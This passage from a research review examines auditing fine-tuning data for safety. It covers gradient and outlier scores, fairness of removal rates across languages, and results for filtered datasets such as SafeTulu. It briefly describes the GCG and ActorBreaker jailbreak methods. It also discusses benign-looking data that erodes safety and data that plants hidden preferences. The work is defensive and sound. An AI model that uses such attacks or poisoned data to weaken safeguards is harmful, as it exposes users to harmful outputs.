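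Changing the model had a larger effect. The rank correlation for self-influence was 0.43 to 0.63 between the 220-million- and 770-million-parameter versions of a model, and 0.29 to 0.59 between two models of the same size with different attention mechanisms. Bejan and colleagues advise caution when applying one model's scores to another. These models were small and trained for narrow tasks, so the figures may not apply to current chat models. The examples that Guan and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged models from other developers, so the most damaging examples may be the same for many models even if the rest of the ranking differs.

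Reference scores can fail badly when the model changes. When Reddy and colleagues used their misaligned Qwen model to compare the coding examples with the Mistral model's harmful answers instead of Qwen's own, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so the secure code usually scored as more dangerous than the insecure code. Using the Mistral model with Qwen's answers lowered the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.832. A provider that replaces its starting model would therefore need to check the ranking again, even with the same dataset and reference set.

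It is also unclear where to set the cutoff for removing examples. All these methods rank the examples in a file, and even a harmless file has a top 20%. None of the scores converts into a predicted rise in the attack success rate, so an auditor cannot derive a cutoff from the limit $\varepsilon$ in a safety certificate. Most of the evidence that the rankings work comes from training on the 100 or 1,000 examples at either end, whereas a 20% cutoff in Alpaca falls at about the 10,000th example. Near that point, whether an example is removed may depend less on how dangerous it is than on the length of its answer or the choice of reference set.

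## Whose data an outlier rule removes

A cutoff of this kind may also remove a far larger share of one group's data than of another's. Suppose a customer uploads 9,000 examples in English and 1,000 in Hindi, and an audit flags 300 of the English examples and 200 of the Hindi ones for removal. The flag rates are then 3.3% and 20%. The gap may mean that the Hindi examples are more dangerous, or only that Hindi is unusual in the uploaded file or in the starting model's training data.

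### Why detectors flag small groups more often

An outlier detector flags rare points, and members of a small group are rare by definition. Most research on this problem concerns decisions about people, such as fraud checks and police stops. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) warn in *FAIROD* that this rarity leads detectors to treat minority membership as a sign of risk. Deleting the column recording each person's group does not solve the problem, because other columns, such as the postcode, carry much of the same information.

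They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each data point into a short code and is trained to rebuild the original from it. A point's outlier score is the error in its rebuilt version. Training minimizes the total error over all points, and learning the patterns of a large group lowers that total more than learning those of a small one, so the network tends to rebuild the small group badly.

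One test used 3,982 tweets and treated the abusive ones as the outliers to find. The smaller group was tweets that a language model had classified as African-American English. Abusive tweets made up 5% of each group, but the ordinary autoencoder flagged 10.2% of the African-American English tweets and 3.7% of the others.

Their fairer detector, FairOD, adds two terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{parity}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

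Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}$ is the usual reconstruction error, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The parity term is the absolute correlation between outlier scores and group membership, so reducing it brings the groups' flag rates closer. The ranking term penalizes changes to the original order within each group. Without it, a detector could equalize the rates by flagging the worst tweets in one group and random tweets in the other.

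FairOD flagged 5.3% of the African-American English tweets and 4.9% of the other tweets. Its AUC was almost unchanged for the larger group (0.574 to 0.569) and rose for the smaller one (0.548 to 0.570). The correction did little harm to accuracy here, but the detector was already close to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. On simulated data that the ordinary detector handled well, a measure of how many true outliers rank near the top fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger group and rose from 0.58 to 0.76 for the smaller one. FairOD does not always narrow the gap in flag rates. On credit-card data, the rates for older and younger customers were 4.5% and 6.4% before the correction and 4.7% and 6.6% after it.

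Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, tackled the same problem in the local outlier factor, or LOF. This popular method compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\mathrm{density}(x')}{\mathrm{density}(x)}$$

A local outlier factor (LOF) score well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose three quarters of the people in a dataset are men, and the distance measure treats people of the same sex as more alike. A woman's nearest neighbours will include many men, who count as relatively distant. Her surroundings therefore look sparse, and she gets a higher score than an equally unusual man. A variant called FairLOF shrinks the distances for people whose neighbours mostly belong to other groups.

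The study measured unfairness as the difference between each group's share of the outliers and its share of the data. On census records of 48,842 people, a mild correction reduced the disparity across marital status, race, sex and nationality by 34%, and a stronger one reduced it by 40%. The reported overlap figures imply that the mild correction replaced about 28 of the 500 flagged people and the stronger one about 56. In a small dataset on the use of Wikipedia in universities, however, the milder correction reduced the disparity by 54% and the stronger one by 14%.

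It is unknown whether FairLOF detects outliers less accurately than ordinary LOF. Deepak P and Abraham had no record of who the true outliers were, so they measured quality by agreement with LOF, the method whose fairness was in doubt. The people on FairLOF's lists had nearly the same total LOF score as those on LOF's lists. This means the lists changed little by LOF's standard, but it doesn't establish whether they became more or less accurate.

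Whether a small group is flagged at a higher rate can depend on the detector. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of equal size with equal shares of outliers, then deleted up to 80% of one group at random. An autoencoder flagged the reduced group at a higher rate, as did isolation forest, which counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. Local outlier factor (LOF) flagged it at a lower rate, because the group's ordinary points had thinned out and its outliers no longer stood out.

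LOF had the opposite fault when a group consisted of many small clusters. As the group split into more clusters, LOF flagged more of its members, and eventually flagged nobody in the other group. Even FairOD wrongly flagged more members of the fragmented group. Hindi training data could easily have this structure, since people write Hindi in its own script, in Roman letters and mixed with English. The study used only simulated data, but it gives good reason to doubt that any one detector is fair to all kinds of groups.

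None of these experiments tested the gradient scores that auditors use for safety. Self-influence, like the autoencoder's error, tends to be large where a model predicts badly. But self-influence is computed from the starting model, so if Hindi examples score high because that model learned little Hindi, adding more of them to the file will not lower their scores.

The choice of cutoff can affect how unequally a rule flags different groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines screening rules that raise an alert when a person's record matches enough attributes. In census data, the most exposed group had 2.5 times as many matches on average as the least exposed. Its false-alert rate was 4 times the least exposed group's when the rule required three matches, and 107 times when it required seven. A stricter cutoff in a dataset audit would remove fewer examples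 from every group, but it could make the ratio between the groups' flag rates much larger.

### Equal flag rates, equal error rates and equal precision

An audit has *equal flag rates* if it removes the same share of each group's examples. It has *equal error rates* if it removes the same share of each group's harmless examples (the false positive rate) and misses the same share of each group's dangerous ones (the false negative rate). It has *equal precision* if the same share of each group's removed examples is dangerous.

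These criteria conflict when dangerous examples are more common in one group. Suppose that 90 of the English examples (1%) and 40 of the Hindi ones (4%) degrade safety. A perfect detector would remove exactly those 130. It would make no errors and have 100% precision in both groups, but its flag rates would be 1% for English and 4% for Hindi.

Real audits also remove harmless examples. The table shows four ways to remove 500 examples from the file, generously assuming that each catches all 130 dangerous ones. They differ only in how they divide the other 370 removals between English and Hindi. Each pair of percentages gives the English figure first.

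| Audit | English removed | Hindi removed | Flag rates | Harmless examples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 300 | 200 | 3.3%, 20% | 2.4%, 16.7% | 30%, 20% |
| Equal flag rates | 450 | 50 | 5%, 5% | 4.0%, 1.0% | 20%, 80% |
| Equal error rates | 424 | 76 | 4.7%, 7.6% | 3.7%, 3.7% | 21%, 53% |
| Equal precision | 346 | 154 | 3.8%, 15.4% | 2.9%, 11.9% | 26%, 26% |

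If the rule flags English and Hindi examples at equal rates, it is about four times as likely to remove a harmless English example as a harmless Hindi one. If it has equal precision in both languages, the ratio is reversed. Someone who had chosen one criterion would therefore see an audit based on the other as unfair.

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this conflict. If $p$ is the share of a group that is truly dangerous, then

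$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same precision, short of 100%, but different values of $p$, they cannot have the same rates for both kinds of error. Her case was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In the data from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups, so the error rates had to differ. The tool rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of the white ones.

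Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% risk in both groups, the average score of dangerous members should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of harmless members. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of dangerous members, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The safety scores for training examples are not probabilities, so an auditor would have to convert them to probabilities before checking the first condition.

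The conflict did not arise in FairOD's tests on real data, because Shekhar and colleagues sampled their datasets so that outliers made up 5% of each group. When Ding and colleagues gave the groups unequal shares of outliers, all four detectors they tested, including FairOD, flagged too many members of the group with fewer true outliers and had lower precision for that group.

Equal flag rates can also mislead anyone who later uses the flagged examples. In the table, when both languages are flagged at the same rate, 80% of the flagged Hindi examples are dangerous, compared with 20% of the English ones. A classifier trained on those 500 flagged examples could learn that Hindi is a strong sign of danger, although 96% of the Hindi examples in the file are harmless.

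### No example carries the true label

The figures of 1% and 4% are invented, and an auditor cannot look up the real ones. A training example's effect varies with the model, the recipe and the rest of the file, so the example has no true label to discover, whereas an investigator can eventually find out whether a suspicious insurance claim was fraudulent. Without true labels, an auditor cannot calculate error rates or precision.

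Flag rates can be measured without labels, which is probably why FairOD and FairLOF try to equalize them across groups. FairOD's ranking term is meant as a proxy for accuracy, but it works only if the original detector ranks the members of each group correctly. That is doubtful for a safety score that nobody has tested in Hindi.

*Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) rejects label-based criteria for the same reason and proposes two that use only the scores. The first compares the groups' average scores, and the second checks whether similar people from different groups get similar scores. An auditor could adapt the second to text by translating a sample of English examples into Hindi and scoring both versions. If the Hindi versions consistently scored higher, the score would be responding to the language. That would not prove an error, since the same data can affect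 safety differently in different languages.

A fine-tuning dataset may contain dozens of languages, and some will be flagged more often than others by chance. If an auditor tests 40 languages separately at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look unfairly treated even when the outlier rule treats them all alike. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) offers a test that limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it reports. The guarantee holds only for large samples, so it is weakest for languages with a few dozen examples, where unfair treatment would also be hardest to notice.

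### What text filters have removed

The clearest evidence of uneven removal comes from older filters for the web text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a large English collection whose makers dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list removed 42% of the documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These categories are rough because a statistical model assigned the dialects. The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. Only about 31% of the removed documents were largely sexual, and the rest included medical, legal and political texts.

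A trained classifier can have similar effects without a word list. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used to choose web pages for GPT-3, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular news articles over ordinary web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points out of 100, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. The scores did not align with other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources.

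These filters were built to catch offensive or badly written text, whereas safety auditors look for something else. The filters are still relevant because they removed text in some dialects without their designers intending it. The effect went unnoticed until researchers compared what the filters removed with what they kept, group by group. A company that audits fine-tuning data could make the same comparison at little cost.

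### What the gradient filter removed from Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues provide such a breakdown for their gradient ranking. They call the dataset that remained after removing the top 20% of Tulu 3 SafeTulu. For comparison, they had a language model rate the safety of every example's text from 0 to 5 and removed the worst 20% by that rating. These are the shares that each method removed from several parts of Tulu 3:

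| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient ranking | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (maths) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenMath GSM8K (maths) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Personas maths | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca (coding) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| Aya (many languages) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| WildChat (public chatbot conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |

Reddy and colleagues take the contrast in maths as a sign that gradients pick up differences that a reader of the text would miss. That may be right, but the judge's even removal rates probably have a simpler explanation. The judge gave only whole-number scores, and the researchers broke ties at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different parts of Tulu 3, including tables and science tasks. The cutoff therefore probably fell among the many examples with the lowest score, and the random tie-breaking chose which of them to drop. If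 so, nearly three quarters of the judge's removals were random.

The uneven gradient rates affect specialist fields more than demographic groups. In NuminaMath, the removed examples contained Python error messages 1.7 times as often as the kept examples. In the personas data, the ranking tended to remove simple arithmetic told as a story and keep problems with explicit algebra. A company building a tutor for young children would therefore lose more of its data than one training for maths competitions. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive, and they did not test whether arithmetic stories harm safety.

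The gradient ranking removed English examples more often than examples in other major languages, the reverse of what the outlier research would suggest. This happened both in WildChat, where English is the most common language, and in Aya, where it makes up only 6.7% of the data. In WildChat, the ranking removed examples in every other major language at 0.26 to 0.65 times the average rate. It removed a conversation in which a user typed "hi" and the assistant offered to help, but kept a story in Filipino.

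Group size cannot explain this, because English lost the most whether it was common or rare. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may be the reason. Another possibility is that the reference set's unsafe answers are in English, so English examples may match them better simply because they share a language. If so, a Hindi reference set could reverse the pattern, and a low flag rate for Hindi might mean only that the audit detected danger in Hindi poorly.

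### Whether to limit removals by group

The simplest way to equalize flag rates is to rank each group separately and remove the same share from the top of each list. Shekhar and colleagues reject this for decisions about people, because the law often forbids using a person's group to decide their case. That objection seems weaker when the groups are languages of training examples. Separate lists become impractical when an auditor wants to balance many attributes. Deepak P and Abraham point out that nationality and ethnicity alone can produce over 2,000 combinations, which is more than the number of cases most audits flag.

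Removing the same share of each group can leave more dangerous examples in the file if they are more common in one group. How many more depends on how much the auditor is willing to remove. In the Hindi example, removing 500 examples at equal rates could include all 40 dangerous Hindi ones. Suppose instead that the auditor had a perfect ranking and removed only 130 examples. At equal rates, 117 would be English and 13 Hindi, so the audit would discard 27 harmless English examples and leave 27 dangerous Hindi ones in the file. The damage those 27 would do is hard to estimate, but Guan and colleagues saw a significant effect from 20 selected examples among 2,000.

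The moral argument for equal rates is also weaker for text than for people. Deepak P and Abraham base it on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not bear burdens because of circumstances they did not choose. An airport search burdens the person searched, but discarding a training example hardly burdens its author, who will probably never know. It instead harms later users whose language or subject the model handles less well, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* warns. For them, how much good Hindi data remains matters more than whether the flag rates match. An auditor could replace all 200 flagged Hindi examples with 200 lower-scoring ones, although suitable replacements may be hard to find for a language with little data.

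People who would simply remove whatever raises risk have the better argument if the score measures risk, but for most groups there is little evidence that it does. Reddy and colleagues tested their filtered models on general knowledge, coding, maths, medicine and other areas, but did not report safety or ability by language. With so little evidence, flag rates of 20% for Hindi and 3.3% for English justify investigating the difference, but not forcing the rates to match.

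The auditor could train one copy of the model on 100 flagged Hindi examples and another on 100 unflagged Hindi examples of similar length, each with several seeds, and do the same for English. Comparing the attack success rates would show whether the score separates more dangerous data from less dangerous data within each language, without needing a true label for any example. If the flagged Hindi data did no more harm than the unflagged Hindi data, removing it would have no benefit. If it did much more harm, it would be wrong to aim for equal flag rates in Hindi and English.

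## Whether removing flagged data keeps the model safe

Researchers often test a score by training a model on the highest-scoring examples. A fine-tuning service would instead remove those examples and train on the rest, so it needs to know whether the remaining data is safe. Filtering usually reduces the damage, sometimes by a lot. But in most tests that include the original model for comparison, training on the filtered data still made the model clearly less safe.

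### SafeTulu

In the largest experiment of this kind, Reddy and colleagues removed the top-scored 20% of Tulu 3 and fine-tuned four models on the rest, using three seeds for each. For comparison, they trained the same models on all of Tulu 3 and on three other versions, each with 20% removed. They chose that 20% at random for one version, by a judge model's rating of the text for another, and by He and colleagues' two-sided gradient score for the third.

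Their main safety test was an attack called GCG. It adds a string of tokens to each harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply, which requires access to the model's parameters. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Content judge | He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
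| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. For OLMo, its lead over the content judge could be random variation between runs, but the improvements for Qwen and the small Llama model are too large for that.

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of "up to 22%". This is the relative reduction for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. The rates for the small Llama and OLMo models fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points. The rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 40% in relative terms, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing data at random lowered the rate by 2.0 points.

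The second attack, ActorBreaker, starts with innocent questions about people, organizations or documents connected to a harmful goal and approaches that goal over several turns of conversation. Training on SafeTulu again gave the lowest rates, but the improvements were smaller. Compared with training on all of Tulu 3, the rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for the small Llama model, from 47.0% to 43.3% for OLMo and from 41.7% to 37.7% for the larger Llama model. The larger Llama model resisted GCG 93% of the time, so a provider that tested only with GCG would greatly overestimate its safety. Reddy and colleagues used a fairly small model to plan the conversations, and they think a stronger one would have succeeded more often.

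Filtering did little harm to the models' abilities. On six tests of general knowledge, instruction-following, maths, coding and medicine, the two Llama models and OLMo scored within 2.5 points of the versions trained on all the data. Qwen seemed to improve, for example from 37.2% to 46.1% at following instructions, but removing data at random raised that score to 45.2%, and results varied widely between runs on the full data. The models also refused harmless but alarming-sounding requests about as often as before, so the lower attack success rates did not come from a general tendency to refuse.

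The comparison with the content judge is less conclusive than the Qwen figures suggest, because tied ratings probably made most of the judge's removals at the 20% cutoff random. Reddy and colleagues also varied the share removed when training the small Llama model, with these attack success rates under GCG:

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | Content judge | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
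| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Up to 10%, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. A judge with a finer rating scale might have matched the other method above 10% too.

Removing 40% of the data eliminated the benefit of the gradient ranking. Reddy and colleagues suggest that as a filter removes more data, it starts to remove examples that support safety. This is plausible for Tulu 3, because even at the 20% cutoff the ranking removed many harmful requests paired with refusals.

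These results show that SafeTulu is a safer dataset than Tulu 3 for the four models, but they can't support the kind of safety certificate defined earlier. That certificate limits how much harm rises from the starting model, and the comparison has no figures for the models before fine-tuning. The remaining rates are also high. Someone with access to the Qwen model's parameters could still get a harmful answer to more than a third of the requests. Customers of a hosted service usually can't run GCG. Plain requests would presumably succeed less often, but neither test measured them.

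### Removing a fifth of Alpaca or Dolly

Zhang and colleagues did measure safety before training. They took 10,000 random examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, removed the 2,000 that each method ranked most dangerous, and trained on the remaining 8,000. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model and dataset | Before training | No filter | SEAL | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
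| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 16.25% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 42.50% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 43.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 66.75% | 62.50% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 53.75% | 50.25% | 47.00% |

(The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly, where the unfiltered figure looks like a copying error. With DataShield, that model's rate was 51.25%.)

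All three methods helped in every row, and DataShield, Zhang and colleagues' own method, helped most. Its lead over LARF is sometimes only a few points, which may not mean much without repeated runs. The comparison also had no random-removal control, although the largest improvements are far bigger than any effect random removal had on Tulu 3.

Suppose a provider allows the attack success rate to rise by at most five percentage points on each of the three safety tests that Zhang and colleagues used. DataShield and LARF would meet that limit only for Llama 3 on Alpaca, where the unfiltered data did the least damage. SEAL would not meet it in any case. A filter that halves the damage is useful, but if the unfiltered data raises the attack success rate by 66 points, the filtered data still raises it by 33, which is a serious failure.

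He and colleagues' gradient score did worse. For Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on Alpaca, removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples lowered the DirectHarm4 rate only from 61.75% to 60.25% and raised the HarmBench rate from 51.5% to 54.5%.

A possible reason comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on only the two ends of each ranking of Dolly. The table also includes a ranking by Llama Guard, a content classifier, based on its estimate of how likely each example was to be unsafe.

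| Ranking method | DirectHarm4 rate, top 1,000 | DirectHarm4 rate, bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| He and colleagues' score | 79.25% | 55.50% |
| LARF | 81.50% | 9.50% |
| DataShield | 91.00% | 2.00% |

If researchers reported only the 1,000 examples each method ranked most dangerous, all four methods would look good at finding dangerous data. But the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard and He and colleagues' score ranked safest did more damage than a random 1,000, which gave a rate of 37%. A filter keeps the lower part of the ranking, so a method's success at the top is little evidence that the remaining data is safe.

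A stricter approach would be to keep only the examples that DataShield ranks as safest, but this would change what the model learns. The safest examples in Dolly mostly involved classification, extracting information from a passage, or answering questions about a supplied text. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were much more common among the most dangerous examples, which also had longer answers. A company building a writing assistant would need to keep its open-ended examples. Zhang and colleagues report only safety results, so it is unclear how much ability the model lost even from the 20% cut.

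### Specialist data and newer models

Filtering helped less on specialist data. In the LARF paper, Li, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets (coding, medical and maths), removed 2,000 with each method, and trained the same three models on the rest. They measured the share of answers to DirectHarm4 that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5 for harm, and compared it with the average for three random removals.

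LARF lowered that share by 2.7 points on average. The largest falls were 6 points, for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on the coding data. On the maths data, LARF changed the share by at most 0.75 points. SEAL did worse than random removal in four of the nine cases, and He and colleagues' score did worse in three. The worst result was for Llama 3.1 on the medical data, where the rate was 11.0% after random removal, 18.0% with SEAL and 20.5% with He and colleagues' score. Task scores stayed within two points of the random baseline, so none of the methods made the model much less useful for the customer's purpose.

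Specialist examples may be so similar that few stand out as dangerous. Li, Li and colleagues accept that filtering data "cannot fully prevent safety degradation" and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

The examples worth removing also seem to depend on the model. He and colleagues' most striking result, as Reddy and colleagues report it, was that training on 100 selected benign examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random 100. In their work on safety offset learning, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three newer models on 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method. They measured harmfulness scores on three tests:

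| Model | Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary Alpaca | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Selected 100 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary Alpaca | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selected 100 | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary Alpaca | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Selected 100 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.19 |

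The selected examples were clearly worse than ordinary ones for the 8B Llama model, but they made little difference to the other two. The newer models may be more robust, or LoRA training may have protected them. If the examples were selected using Llama 2, as in He and colleagues' main experiments, the selection may also not carry over to newer models. In any of these cases, removing a published list of dangerous examples would do little to keep a service that runs Qwen3 safe.

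### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

An auditor may not need to rank examples at all. To decide whether to accept a file, it would be enough to forecast what the model will do after training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to do this without any training. They run every example through the starting model, record the internal state at the last token, and average these states over the $n$ examples at each layer $l$:

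$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

They then give the untrained model test questions and add a multiple of this average to its internal state $a^{(l)}$ as it answers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour in question. The scaling factor $\alpha$ controls how strongly the average is added. The idea is that the average contains faint traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding it makes those traces visible.

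The first four datasets in the table contain harmless text unrelated to the animal, person or place in question, and the behaviour is the model naming it as a favourite. For the other datasets, the behaviour is giving unsafe answers. All figures are for Qwen3-14B.

| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
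| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Alpaca examples, some about safety | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Alpaca examples, none about safety | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

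The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good, while a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both found nothing in the same data. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses most of the effect. The New York forecast predicted a rise, but the model almost stopped naming the city after training. Training on ordinary data had much the same effect (0.8%), so the fall probably had little to do with the hidden preference.

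The safety forecasts all have the right direction, but an auditor who used them to apply a limit of five percentage points would have been wrong in three of the four cases, all except the insecure code. The auditor would have rejected both Alpaca files, which stayed within the limit, and accepted the secure code, which exceeded it.

The choice of scaling factor makes this record look better than it is. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and took "the best result" as the forecast. An auditor who doesn't yet know the outcome cannot tell which result is best. The forecast also varies widely with $\alpha$. For the Alpaca examples without safety topics, it is 46.90% with $\alpha=1$, 52.10% with $\alpha=2$ and 1.10% with $\alpha=3$, where the model's answers break down into nonsense.

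For the Alpaca file that includes safety topics, subtracting the average made the model less safe, just as adding it did, with rates of 46% to 48%. This casts doubt on what the safety forecasts measure, because adding and subtracting the average should have opposite effects if it carries a specific signal about safety. Some of the predicted rise may therefore come from disturbing the model, although adding a random direction of the same kind lowered the rate to 35.68%.

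The panda forecast took about seven and a half minutes on one A100 chip, compared with 42 minutes for the actual fine-tuning. With only about 35 more minutes, the auditor could have fine-tuned the model and seen the real result. The time saved would matter more for larger models and files. The method may work less well on realistic files, because every example in the test files carried the hidden preference. Wang, Xu and colleagues leave mixtures of ordinary and biased examples to future work.

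### Forecasts in terms of concepts

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for separate concepts that training might strengthen, rather than combining everything in a dataset into a single average. They study preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They describe each answer using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal states into features that people can often interpret. They then use statistical tests to find the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers. A flattery feature that appears mostly in preferred answers suggests that training will make the model more flattering.

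The approach rests on a standard result about training with a reward. If the reward combines several independent concepts, the best possible model $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x)=\log \pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y)+K(x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c_i(x,y)$ measures how strongly answer $y$ expresses concept $i$, $\beta$ limits how far the model may move, and $K(x)$ does not depend on the answer. Each concept contributes its own term, so in principle a developer can remove the term for flattery and keep the one for accuracy. Concepts in real data often occur together, though, and then the terms do not separate so neatly.

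Bhalla and colleagues used this analysis on Dolci, a public preference dataset, to find that training on it made the model easier to jailbreak. The forecast is a list of suspicions, and the developer still has to judge which matter. The analysis also needs pairs of answers, which ordinary fine-tuning files do not have.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared filtering with other remedies. They rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. One remedy removed the tokens that expressed the trait. The others kept the data but changed what the model learned from it, by adding a prompt that asked for the trait during training, shifting the model's internal states towards the trait, or subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Each of these provides another explanation for the trait, so training puts less pressure on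 the model to adopt it permanently.

All the remedies reduced the traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits. A trait like cheerfulness can affect a whole answer, including words that look neutral alone. If a general tendency to comply is spread through a dataset in the same way, filtering may leave much of it behind. But the traits in this experiment were added deliberately, so the results are only weak evidence about benign data.

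### Why a good ranking can leave an unsafe dataset

Reddy and colleagues used gradients to separate insecure from secure code, with an AUC of 0.865 in the Mistral model that had already trained on the insecure code. A rough calculation shows that a filter with this AUC would still miss insecure code.

Suppose the scores of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples follow bell curves of equal width, and an auditor removes the highest-scoring half of the combined file. With an AUC of 0.865, about 1,300 of the remaining 6,000 examples would be insecure. With the Qwen model's AUC of 0.604, about 2,600 would be. An auditor would need the ranking before the model trains on the insecure code, and at that point the Mistral model's AUC was 0.431. The same cut would then leave about 3,300 insecure examples, a larger share than in the original file.

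A larger scoring model does not solve this problem. For Qwen coding models not trained on the insecure code, AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

Whether 1,300 remaining examples are too many depends on how harm grows with their number, and it may not grow proportionally. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on different 1,000-example mixtures of their safety offset examples and ordinary Alpaca data.

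| Share of safety offset examples | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |

Replacing the first 300 risky examples lowered the attack success rate by 64 points, while replacing the next 600 lowered it by only 19. A filter that finds 300 risky examples could therefore make one file much safer and another only slightly safer, even if it ranks examples equally accurately in both. The examples Guan and colleagues selected did significant damage even when they made up only 1% of a file, so the relationship between the number of risky examples and the attack success rate also depends on the kind of example.

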